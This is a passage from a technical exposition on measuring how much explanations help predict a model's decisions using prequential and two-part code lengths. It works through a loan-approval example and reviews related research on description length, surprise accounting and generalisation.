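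Another experiment, on the HotpotQA dataset, is a real counterpart to the 16 loan decisions. HotpotQA contains questions that seem to require several steps, such as whether Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier come from the same country. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether breaking such questions into simpler ones helps. Perez and colleagues marked the paragraphs that answered the simpler questions, and every method of choosing them shortened the code. For a pretrained model, the benefit grew as the model began to learn the task, then shrank once it had enough examples to do the task without the help, so studies that measured only final performance could easily have missed it.

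The method can also show which properties of the text help predict a dataset's labels. In MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, restoring the order of shuffled words shortened the code from 75 to 50 per cent of the length obtained by predicting from label frequencies alone. In a set of film reviews, hiding nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers made the code 1,732 bits longer than hiding the same share of words at random.

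### Encoding a model's own choices

All these experiments encode correct labels. To test simulatability, the tester has to change what the sender transmits. The tester runs the task model on every input, records its choices *ŷ*, and obtains an explanation *e* of each one. The score is then

saving = *L*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *L*(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*)

The blocks, the order of the decisions, the training procedure and the random seeds stay the same in both runs.

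This change can reverse an explanation's effect on code length. When the postcode model refuses someone who would have repaid, the true explanation, that the postcode is on the list, shortens the code for the model's choices. The same explanation could mislead a simulator that is predicting whether applicants repay, and so lengthen the code for repayment.

A prequential code doesn't prevent leakage. If the branch reads "refused, because the application was refused" before it decodes the decision, its simulator needs only a few examples to learn what the word "refused" means. The 16 decisions would then cost little more than the 2 bits for the first block, far below the 6.6 bits for the useful explanations. The solution is to release each explanation only after head office has sent the decision. The simulator can learn from it before the next block but can't use it to predict the decision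 it explains, as in the student–teacher test by Pruthi and colleagues. The forecast for decision *n* becomes

*p<sub>i</sub>*(*ŷ<sub>n</sub>* | *x<sub>n</sub>*)

where *p<sub>i</sub>* has trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* applications, choices and explanations. The circular letter now saves nothing, apart from any accidental effect on training, while the list of postcodes can still save bits on later decisions.

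The closest published match to this procedure seems to be *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, which calculates prequential code lengths as part of its evaluation of highlighted words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same formula. Holtzman and colleagues had already proposed judging a description of a model's behaviour by how much it helps compress the model's outputs. The idea also extends to people. Sporring's *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of software that learns to outline objects in images, describes a code for a person's corrections, based on a shared model's forecasts of where the person will mark the image.

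*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations directly into a predictor and checks how well it matches the model, so it measures what the explanations provide to someone who already knows how to read them. A prequential code also counts the extra bits needed while the simulator learns to read them. In one of the paper's examples, reading the wrong field of a method's output reverses the direction of every explanation, and the resulting predictor does worse than always guessing the average. A simulator that learned from past decisions could discover the reversal, and its score would include the extra bits it needed before then.

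### Simulators that learn from the prompt

Retraining the simulator takes a lot of computing. Nine blocks require eight training runs, so repeating them with five random seeds, with and without explanations, takes 80 runs for a single kind of simulator, before any tuning. Using a large language model as the simulator avoids retraining because it can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

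Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that this kind of learning gives a prequential code directly. The language model forecasts each item in a sequence from the items before it. In effect, it is both the training procedure and the trained predictor. Its fixed weights determine how it learns, and its internal activations hold what it has learned from the prompt so far. The sum of its log losses,

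Σ<sub>*t*</sub> −log₂ *p*(*d<sub>t</sub>* | *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

is exactly the prequential code length of the sequence *d*, with a new forecast after every item.

In the loan office, the tester would write a prompt with the first application, its decision and its explanation, then the same for the second applicant, and so on. The tester then adds up the log losses on the decisions alone, because the branch already has the applications and the bits needed to send the explanations aren't counted. The language model reads from left to right, so placing each explanation after its decision keeps the explanation from revealing that decision before the model predicts it. If the tester can see the probability of every word in the prompt, a single pass gives all 16 losses. A second pass over a prompt without explanations gives the baseline. The tester should rescale the probabilities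 of "approved" and "refused" to add up to 1, or the losses will include extra bits for the probability the simulator gave to other words.

The first block doesn't need a uniform code, because the language model can make a forecast before it sees any decisions. Its training on text about credit may already let it encode the first decision in less than 1 bit. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a complete description of the data would also have to include the learner, and a language model takes an enormous number of bits to describe. This extra length cancels when the same language model makes both passes, but not when the tester compares the code lengths of two different language models.

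The method depends on how well the language model learns from its prompt. Elmoznino and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a version of Mastermind in which the player must work out a secret eight-digit code. GPT-4 received a description of the task and a series of guesses with their results, then had to predict the result of another guess. Its log loss was higher than that of a simple forecaster that used only how often each result appeared in the prompt. A much smaller network trained on many Mastermind games did far better. Newer language models may also do better, but a tester would need to check this for the task at hand.

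A simulator that learns badly can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose encoding 16 binary decisions with a language model takes 20 bits without explanations and 15 with them. The explanations save 5 bits relative to the first pass, but only 1 bit relative to a uniform code, which takes 16 bits and involves no learning. The tester can correct for this by letting each pass use the uniform code when it is shorter, and adding 1 bit to indicate which code was used. The totals are then 17 and 16 bits, a saving of 1 bit.

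The order of the examples can also have a large effect on the code length, as Elmoznino and colleagues note, so the tester should average over several orders and use the same ones in both passes. Adding explanations also lengthens the prompt, which could itself affect the forecasts. A third pass with the explanations shuffled among the decisions would show how much of the saving depends on their content.

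The ALMANACS benchmark already used a similar method, but it always gave GPT-4 ten examples, so the benchmark's score measures only one point on the learning curve. A prequential version would start with no examples, add them one at a time, and sum the loss in bits over every step.

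## Charging for the length of the explanation

A prequential code's length includes the bits needed to learn to read explanations, but not the bits in the explanations themselves. Suppose the lender's first letter explains one refusal and also lists the model's decisions on all 1,000 applications in the batch. A simulator that has read this letter can look up the other 999 decisions, so the code length falls almost to zero. Releasing each explanation after its decision doesn't prevent this, because the first letter lists all the later decisions. No explanation could score better, but the list doesn't help a simulator predict decisions on applications outside the batch.

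Existing prequential scores don't count the length of the explanation. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* gives a small neural network the importance scores of the top-ranked words and counts only the bits needed for the answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a prequential code has no penalty for the complexity of the predictor either. Unlike the predictor, an explanation has to be sent and read, so its length should count.

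A *two-part code* charges for the explanation as well as the choices. Head office sends the explanation *e*, then whatever the branch still needs to work out the model's choices *ŷ* from the applications *x*:

total = *L*(*e*) + *L*(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest total, so every extra clause has to save more bits than it takes to state. Quinlan and Rivest (1989) used this principle to choose decision trees in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that the sender of a neural network has to round the weights to some precision, and that this choice affects the result. A rule in words has few numbers to round, such as the 40 in "over 40 per cent".

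### A rule, its exceptions and a table of answers

Suppose the postcode model makes 1,000 decisions, of which 300 are refusals. Head office and the branch both have the applications and have agreed on a simple language for rules. In this language, three bits identify one of the five fields. For a numerical field, one more bit shows whether high or low values lead to refusal, and seven bits give the threshold. For the postcode field, eight bits give the number of postcodes on the list, and each listed postcode takes another eight bits, since the town has 256 postcodes.

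The debt rule takes 3 + 1 + 7 = 11 bits. It gets 80 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, so head office also sends the number of refusals above the threshold and the number below it, using 10 bits for each. The branch turns these counts into forecasts, and the decisions then take another 378 bits.

| What head office sends first | Bits to state it | Bits for the decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of refusals | 10 | 881 | 891 |
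| The debt rule | 11 + 20 = 31 | 378 | 409 |
| The debt rule and a list of its 80 exceptions | 11 + 10 + 800 = 821 | 0 | 821 |
| The list of twelve refused postcodes | 3 + 8 + 96 = 107 | 0 | 107 |
| A full table of answers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the score left out the length of the explanation, the last three rows would tie at zero bits. With length included, the list of postcodes scores best by a wide margin and the table of answers scores worst.

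Listing the exceptions to the debt rule doubles the total, because each exception takes a 10-bit applicant number. A more efficient code could send all the exceptions in about 398 bits, but the total would still be 419 bits, slightly more than for the debt rule alone. Listing exceptions one at a time only moves bits from the decisions to the explanation. The postcode list is also a rule with exceptions ("approve everybody except applicants from these twelve postcodes"), but each 8-bit exception covers 25 refusals on average.

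The result depends on the number of decisions. With only 100, the debt rule takes 63 bits in total, the table of answers 100 and the postcode list 107. The debt rule therefore scores best, even though it is false and the postcode list is true. From about 200 decisions, the postcode list has a lower total than the debt rule.

### Compressing a model's behaviour

Holtzman and colleagues apply the same principle to models that generate text or images. They define a *behaviour* as a function that takes the model's input and predicts some feature of its output. It might give the probability that an image generator will draw a dog, or predict whether a language model will get stuck repeating itself. They value a behaviour by how much it helps compress the model's outputs, measured by mutual information.

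Mutual information alone would favour a copy of a deterministic model, but they want descriptions that point to regularities, from which people can form new hypotheses and make predictions in other contexts. They therefore look for the behaviour *B* that minimises

|*C*(*B*)| + α *H*(*M* | *B*)

where |*C*(*B*)| is the number of bits needed to state the behaviour, *H*(*M* | *B*) is the average number of bits still needed for each of the model's outputs, and α sets the balance between them.

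They average the bits over a chosen distribution of inputs, such as articles to be summarised. They reject adding up the bits over every possible input because most models have a huge range of possible outputs that they hardly ever produce. If the distribution gave every string of characters the same weight, a good description would have to predict the model's responses to long strings of gibberish.

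The weight α works like the number of outputs. In the loan office, the debt rule leaves 0.378 bits of uncertainty per decision and the postcode list leaves none. The totals in the table use an α of 1,000, but with an α of 100 the debt rule has the lower total. Holtzman and colleagues suggest a larger α when there are many outputs but don't fix a value.

If α is large enough, even a full copy of the model wins again. Storing 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits. Once α exceeds about 112 billion, this copy has a lower total than a short description that leaves 1 bit per output unpredicted. So the penalty counts a copy's length against it but doesn't rule copies out. The list of postcodes is a complete copy of the lender's rule, and it wins because it is short.

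### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, uses a similar sum for a different question. It wants to explain why a particular network behaves as it does, given the way the network is built. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* set out the formula:

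total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, on the same scale as log loss.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The same eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate joins the two halves. The gates look haphazard, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC explains this by pointing out more and more of the structure:

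| Structure pointed out so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left in the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation's length includes one bit for each feature that could just as easily have been otherwise. The final gate could have been an AND, which adds 1 bit. The two halves have 15 pairs of places where a NOT gate could go. In the first layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers the two places always match. This adds 15 bits, one for each pair. The seven pairs of AND and OR gates add 7 more.

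The remaining surprise measures how unlikely 256 TRUE outputs would be to somebody who knew only the structure explained so far. With no explanation, each output has a 1/2 probability of being TRUE and contributes 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. This pattern takes 15 bits to describe and removes 15.08 bits of surprise across all 256 outputs. The last step shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

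The circuit has no further structure, because its designer chose the top half at random, then copied and negated it to make the bottom half. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of facts that a network has memorised, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

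A two-part code for the outputs would be much shorter, because the rule "always TRUE" predicts all 256 outputs and takes only a few bits to state. That rule is enough to predict the circuit, but it doesn't explain why those particular gates always produce TRUE. The 23 bits are therefore the length of an explanation of the circuit, which can be much longer than a rule that predicts its outputs.

In 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied the method to small trained networks. One network with ten parameters picks out the smaller of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation of its accuracy has a total surprise of about 40 bits:

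- 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of the parameters
- 4 bits for comparing pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input
- 22 bits for finding that the coefficients in two other regions match to within about 1 part in 2,048

ARC considers this a full understanding, because 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training. It says it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. It now concentrates instead on measuring how accurately an explanation estimates a network's performance for a given amount of computing.

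### How simple an explanation can be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. The proof measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. If *f* is the model, *g* is the explanation, and

*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*

then *g* gives a different output from *f* on at least one input. The constant *c* depends only on the programming language.

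If the explanation matched the model on every input, the two would be the same function. The short program for the explanation would then also compute the model, so the model's shortest program couldn't be any longer than that one.

The theorem assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that the explanation gives an output for every input, including applications nobody will ever submit. An explanation could be wrong only on those applications and still predict all 1,000 decisions in a test. The theorem doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

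Kolmogorov complexity here depends on what the model does, regardless of its size. If a neural network with a million parameters refuses exactly the applicants from twelve postcodes, its complexity is that of the postcode list, and the list explains its decisions perfectly. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a tester can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular explanation is too short.

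### Choosing the language

The totals for the 1,000 decisions depended on a language designed for credit rules. If head office instead writes its explanations in English, at 8 bits per character, "Refuse if debts exceed 40%" has 26 characters and takes 208 bits. Adding 20 bits for the two counts and 378 for the decisions gives a total of 606 bits. "Approve all except" followed by twelve postcodes, at five characters each including a space, has 78 characters and takes 624 bits by itself, so the false debt rule now has a lower total than the true list.

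Rao gives a standard theorem that changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but explanations written for people are short. Switching to English added 197 bits to the debt rule and 517 to the postcode list, which reversed their order.

Some researchers count *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a hypothesis's token count in place of its program length, then rescales it so that the shortest hypothesis scores 1 and the longest 0. Adding a much longer hypothesis to the list can therefore make others look simpler. The rescaled score is also not in bits, so it can't be added to a log loss. A tester could get a length in bits by assigning every token the same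 number of bits, about 15.6 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

A language model could give a shorter code by assigning fewer bits to more predictable words. Any such code also assumes that some explanations are more likely than others. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by setting the length of a hypothesis *h* at −log₂ *P*(*h*), where *P*(*h*) is its probability before anyone has seen the data. A language model trained on many refusal letters would probably assign few bits to "debts exceed 40 per cent" and many to a list of postcodes. The code would therefore favour explanations that resemble the usual reasons for a refusal, whether or not they are true.

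Shared knowledge can also shorten an explanation. Suppose both offices already have a map that divides the town into 16 districts, and the twelve postcodes make up District 7. Head office can then identify them with 4 bits instead of 104. This is fair if the map existed before anybody saw the decisions. If head office draws the map afterwards, it can build the answers into the language, even defining a single digit to mean the whole table of 1,000 answers. The tester therefore has to fix the language before seeing the model's choices, and should base it on what the intended readers already know.

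### Short descriptions and readable ones

Even in a well-chosen language, a short explanation can be hard to use. Suppose a lender refuses applicant number *n* whenever the *n*th binary digit of π is 1. A short program reproduces every decision, but few brokers could work out the next one by hand. Rao takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but this measure leaves out the effort of running the program. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of people. They mention a possible alternative, epiplexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces as a measure for observers with limited computing power.

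In practice, length seems to be a weak guide to usefulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) added explanations to language models' prompts and found no clear relation between an explanation's length and how much it helped the models solve tasks. The tasks did not involve predicting another model's choices, and the paper calls for more controlled experiments.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use description length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to *sparse autoencoders*, programs that rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These describe the network's internal states, so a good score doesn't show that anybody can predict its choices. If *k* features out of *D* are active and each active value takes *B* bits, the description takes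 at most about

*k* (*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits per token. For one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a typical autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000 and values of 7 bits, which makes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 of the layer's values directly takes 5,376.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, because they seem to have multiplied the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. The autoencoder's description is still the shortest, although it loses some detail and the other two do not. None of these figures includes the dictionary itself. A typical autoencoder's dictionary adds little length when spread over enough data, but the extreme dictionary would have too many entries for anyone to send.

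When they trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Denser descriptions used small dots, and sparser ones used almost whole digits. For an explanation to be interpretable, they require *independent additivity* as well as shortness, which means a person can understand each feature separately and combine the results. Otherwise, there would be too many combinations of features for a reader to keep in mind.

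A description can also be short without reflecting how the model works. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small language model's parameters into simple components, aiming to use as few as possible for each input. They point out that if every training example had its own component, each example would need only one and the components would reproduce every output, but they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. To prevent this, they require that the components an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output. They concede that the length of a description of the parameters is only a stand-in for the length of a description of the computation, which nobody yet has a principled way to measure.

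Gauderis and colleagues count both the length of an explanation and the bits needed to correct it, as in a two-part code. They accept that the length depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and abilities. Because the experimenter can check an explanation directly against the network, they limit how far it may depart from the network and look for the shortest one within that limit, rather than minimising the sum. Their limit applies to each component of the network, but a tester could set one for predictions too. If an explanation had to predict at least 95 per cent of the lender's decisions, the debt rule would fail at 92 per cent. The postcode list would then be the shortest explanation to pass, even when written in English, at 624 bits against 8,000 for a table of answers that uses one letter per decision.

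## Where the two scores disagree, and why

Suppose a lender tests two kinds of letter on the same 200 decisions. The A letters plainly state the model's main rule, which a broker would work out from the first 20 decisions anyway. The B letters use a numerical code that confuses the broker at first, but they contain a detail the broker would never find alone. Compared with sending no letters, A saves 2 bits over the first 20 decisions and nothing afterwards. B adds 2 bits over the first 20 decisions, then saves 0.05 bits on each later one.

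| Decisions after the first 20 | Total bits saved by A | Total bits saved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 180 | 2 | 7 |

By prequential code length, B breaks even with no explanation after 40 further decisions and overtakes A after 80. In a held-out test, B scores better than A right after the first 20 decisions, because it then saves 0.05 bits per new decision and A saves none. A tester would need a fairly large test set to detect this: if the saving varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, bringing the 95 per cent margin of error down to 0.05 bits takes about 400 test decisions.

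The held-out test shows which letters give better forecasts once a broker has learned to read them. The code length measures how much the letters help over the whole batch, so it also counts the broker's wrong forecasts while learning. A is better for a broker who will send this lender 50 applications, and B is better for one who will send thousands.

### Learning costs in place of a penalty

Prequential coding discourages overfitting even though its formula contains no penalty for complexity. Suppose two brokers forecast 128 decisions, eight from each of the town's 16 districts, and 32 of the decisions are refusals. The simple broker keeps one running refusal rate for the whole town, and the flexible broker keeps a separate rate for each district. After *r* refusals in *n* decisions, each gives the next refusal a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so every rate starts at 1/2. The code lengths,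 in bits, depend on how the model behaves:

| What the model does | One rate for the town | Sixteen district rates |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses two of the eight applicants in every district | 107.2 | 127.6 |
| Refuses everybody in four districts and nobody elsewhere | 107.2 | 50.7 |

In the first case, the flexible broker has to learn the same refusal rate 16 times, which adds 20.4 bits to its code. Scoring both brokers on decisions they had already studied would never reveal this disadvantage, because 16 fitted rates always fit those decisions at least as well as one. In the second case, the districts matter, and the flexible broker's code is less than half as long as the other broker's. Unlike weight decay, comparing code lengths doesn't require anyone to choose the strength of a penalty.

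The extra code length depends only on what the simulator still has to learn, not on its number of parameters. A tiny network that starts with bad forecasts can therefore add much more to the code than a language model with billions of parameters that already forecasts well.

### What the total depends on

Counting early mistakes also favours explanations that the simulator learns quickly. The false but familiar debt explanation could therefore save more bits at first than the list of postcodes.

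The simulator's starting weights can also change the result. The marked paragraphs that Perez and colleagues added to HotpotQA questions shortened the code more for a network that started from random weights than for a pretrained one of the same design.

Block sizes affect the code length because the simulator doesn't learn within a block. Voita and Titov retrained their predictors at roughly doubling intervals. They trained the last one on half the data and used its predictions to encode the other half. If a simulator had to train on 60 per cent of the decisions before the B letters helped it predict, the code length with these blocks would not reflect that help, but a held-out test after training on all the decisions would.

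The order of the decisions makes no difference to the two brokers who keep running rates, but it does to a neural network. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, random shuffling makes the code length vary without changing its expected value. The order within each example can also matter. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* compares networks trained on chess games written as the moves followed by the final board with networks trained on the board followed by the moves. With enough computing power, the networks given the board first had a higher remaining loss but learned more structure, by the paper's measure. Similarly, putting a lender's letter before or after the application details could affect how much a simulator learns from the letter.

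The description length depends heavily on the choice of learner, and the penalty for overconfident early predictions can make up most of it. Perez and colleagues let the best of ten models encode each block, and adjusted each model's confidence on a development set before scoring it. These steps make the result less dependent on any one learner, but it still depends on the ten they chose.

### The catch-up phenomenon

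Early losses can also keep a predictor's total code length above a rival's long after it has started to forecast better. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) illustrates this catch-up phenomenon with Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One program forecasts each character from the previous character, and another uses the previous two. The second program has many more frequencies to learn, so it does worse for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its code is some 40,000 bits longer. It then forecasts better, but its total code length doesn't drop below the first program's until about character 310,000. Anyone who chooses by total code length will use the worse program for the 210,000 characters in between, which adds an average of 0.19 bits per character.

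The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the lender's letters. After 20 decisions, A's total is 4 bits shorter than B's. A tester who always uses the letters with the shorter total will keep using A for another 80 decisions, although B forecasts each one better.

Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. *Bayesian model averaging* weights each predictor in proportion to the probability it has given to all the data so far. If two predictors start with equal weights, a lead of 4 bits makes one weight 16 times the other, and a lead of 40,000 bits leaves the trailing predictor with almost no influence.

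Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij propose averaging over sequences of predictors instead, such as "use the first program until character 100,000, then the second". Their method, the *switch distribution*, gives each possible sequence a starting probability and updates it as the data arrive. On the novel, it begins to favor the second program almost as soon as that program starts predicting better. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of observations times the number of predictors.

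Switching helps less in a small test. For the B letters, a tester could avoid losing 2 bits at the start by beginning with a simulator that ignores the letters and later switching to one that reads them. But stating when to switch would take 7.6 bits if the switch is equally likely to come at any of the 200 decisions. For the novel, stating the switching point takes fewer than 20 bits, and switching saves tens of thousands.

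Van Erven and colleagues link the delay to an old trade-off in statistics. Choosing by prequential code length is usually *consistent*, meaning that if one of the candidate models is true, the chance of choosing it approaches 1 as the data grow. Leave-one-out cross-validation, a form of held-out testing, is often inconsistent but typically gives better predictions. Its advantage is clearest when no candidate is exactly true but more complex candidates get closer and closer to the truth. Van Erven and colleagues prove that under broad conditions the switch distribution is consistent and that, in several standard problems, its predictions also improve as fast as any method's can.

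Consistency is valuable when one of the candidate explanations may be exactly right, as with a lender whose model follows a short list of postcodes. Good predictions matter more for a large neural network, because no short explanation of one is likely to be exactly right.

### The number of decisions and the target loss

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) criticise both scores for depending on the size of the dataset in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They compare representations of the same data, using correct labels as targets rather than a model's choices. They plot the predictor's loss on new examples against the number of examples it has trained on. Held-out loss is the height of this curve at one point, and prequential code length is the area under it up to that point. Mutual information depends on the height the curve would approach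 with unlimited data and a predictor flexible enough to learn the true frequencies.

An explanation's saving in code length is the area between two such curves, one with the explanation and one without. With the A letters, the curves differ only at the left. With B, they cross, so whether the saving is positive or negative depends on where the tester stops.

In one experiment, Whitney and colleagues trained small networks to identify handwritten digits from three kinds of input: raw pixels, features from a network pretrained on photographs, and codes from an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress the digits and then reconstruct them. The table gives their results in nats.

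| Input | Loss after 60 examples | Code length for 60 | Loss after 31,936 examples | Code length for 31,936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph features | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 |
| Autoencoder codes | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 |

The autoencoder codes are best on both scores with 60 examples, and the photograph features are best on both with 31,936. At the larger size, the two scores disagree about the other inputs, since raw pixels give a lower final loss but autoencoder codes give a description about 2 per cent shorter. The advantage of the autoencoder codes comes early, as it does for the A letters.

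Held-out testing therefore does not remove the dependence on the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues show this with an artificial task in which the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the correct answer with random errors added, so a predictor can use it immediately but can never remove the errors. The other is the raw input, which is useless until the predictor has seen enough examples to learn which bits count, but then allows perfect predictions. Held-out accuracy and code length both rank the noisy answer higher on small datasets and the raw input higher on large ones.

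They propose fixing the loss that counts as success, ε, and measuring what it takes to get there. *Sample complexity* is the smallest number of training examples after which the expected loss is no more than ε. *Surplus description length* is the total loss above that level:

SDL(ε) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max(0, *L<sub>i</sub>* − ε)

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the expected loss on a new example after training on *i* examples. If the loss eventually stays at or below ε, the sum stops growing, while the ordinary code length keeps growing as long as some randomness remains. With ε set at 0.1 nats, the photograph features needed 3,395 examples and 261 nats, and raw pixels needed 31,936 examples and 1,837 nats. The autoencoder codes never reached the target, so the result shows only that they need more than 31,936 examples, which warns the tester that the data are too limited for a reliable ranking.

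The new measures require choosing ε instead of a dataset size, and the winner can also depend on ε. Suppose the loss per decision settles at 0.30 bits with the A letters or no letters, and at 0.25 bits with the B letters. If ε is 0.27, the loss with A never gets that low, so B wins. If ε is 0.30 and all the early losses are above that level, A wins by 4 bits, and B's later improvement below 0.30 doesn't count.

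Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on all the raw data. The equivalent for explanations would be the loss of a well-trained simulator that isn't given them. In this example that loss is 0.30 bits, and using it as ε would hide what B adds. It would make more sense to base ε on how accurate brokers need to be, and Whitney and colleagues recommend something similar for practical systems. They accept that held-out performance may be the right measure when the amount of data is fixed, and mutual information when data are free and unlimited. All their measures still depend on the learner.

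### Separating learning from final performance

*Excess description length*, the measure proposed in the 2026 paper of that name, connects the two scores directly. It subtracts from the prequential code length the bits that the finished simulator would need for the same number of new decisions:

EDL = prequential code length − *n* × held-out loss

The remainder is the extra loss from learning. Surplus description length subtracts the best loss the learner could reach, which is usually unknown. EDL subtracts the loss the learner actually reached, so a tester can compute EDL from one training run and a test set.

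Applied to the runs with and without letters, the formula splits each saving into two parts. Here are the bits saved over all 200 decisions:

| Letters | From better final forecasts | From cheaper learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | −3 | 7 |

B's learning takes 3 bits more than learning without letters. It added two of these at the start, and the third comes from not saving 0.05 bits per decision over the first 20 decisions.

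A simulator that learns nothing has an EDL near zero, so a low EDL isn't a good result by itself. The paper shows this for random labels, which training can't make predictable. An explanation that stopped the simulator from learning would seem to make learning easier, and only the first column would show the damage. The expected EDL can be negative if training makes the simulator worse on new cases. The paper proves that it can't be negative when no training step raises the expected loss on new cases. Training for too long on a small dataset can break that condition.

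*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses a similar division to predict what a network will learn. In this account, an ideal learner chooses the predictor with the shortest two-part code for the training examples. With enough examples, a complex predictor's lower loss makes up for its longer description, just as B overtakes A after 4/0.05 = 80 further decisions.

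Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Small watermarks revealed which source an image came from, but using them meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. The account predicts that networks with little data will rely on colour rather than shape, and that networks with a great deal of data may rely on the watermarks rather than shape. Marty and colleagues report that the networks' reliance on these features shifted as predicted, though they tested this only on images designed for the experiment.

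If simulators behave this way, the size of a test affects what they learn as well as how they score. With a few hundred letters, a simulator might learn the stated reasons. With 100,000, it might also learn that one branch words its refusals oddly. Both scores would then improve on further letters from that branch, and only testing the simulator on decisions from other branches would show that the new knowledge doesn't transfer.

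### Whether short codes predict good generalisation

One possible defence of prequential coding is that a simulator that learns quickly is likely to do well on new cases. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) tests a version of this claim using *prequential regret*, which is the code length minus the finished network's loss on its own training data. Across 540 image-recognition networks, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss. An estimate of the mutual information between the training data and the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the same gap. On a second, harder set of images, regret again tracked the gap closely, except in three networks that had barely learned the task and had negative regret.

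Some of the correlation comes from how the score is computed. Most of a prequential code consists of losses on examples the network hasn't trained on yet, so subtracting the training loss gives a number close to the generalization gap it is supposed to predict. The result does show that a tester can estimate this gap without a separate test set.

The paper also proves an upper limit on test errors that depends on regret, assuming the network fits its training labels closely enough. But the limit for deterministic training is too loose to be useful. Accounting for every possible division of the examples into training and test sets raises the limit so much that it never rules out every test prediction being wrong. The support for regret as a guide to generalisation therefore comes from the experiments.

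### Do prequential codes overstate what was learned?

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that prequential codes greatly overestimate how long a description of the trained network needs to be. A prequential code has to reproduce the exact training data, including random details from which the network learns nothing.

Their alternative sends a network that has learned from equivalent data, without sending the original data:

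1. The network, called the student, generates many possible training examples from its own forecasts, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. A teacher network, usually trained on real data, picks one of them by a rule that makes the chosen examples follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen example, and both sides train the student on it.

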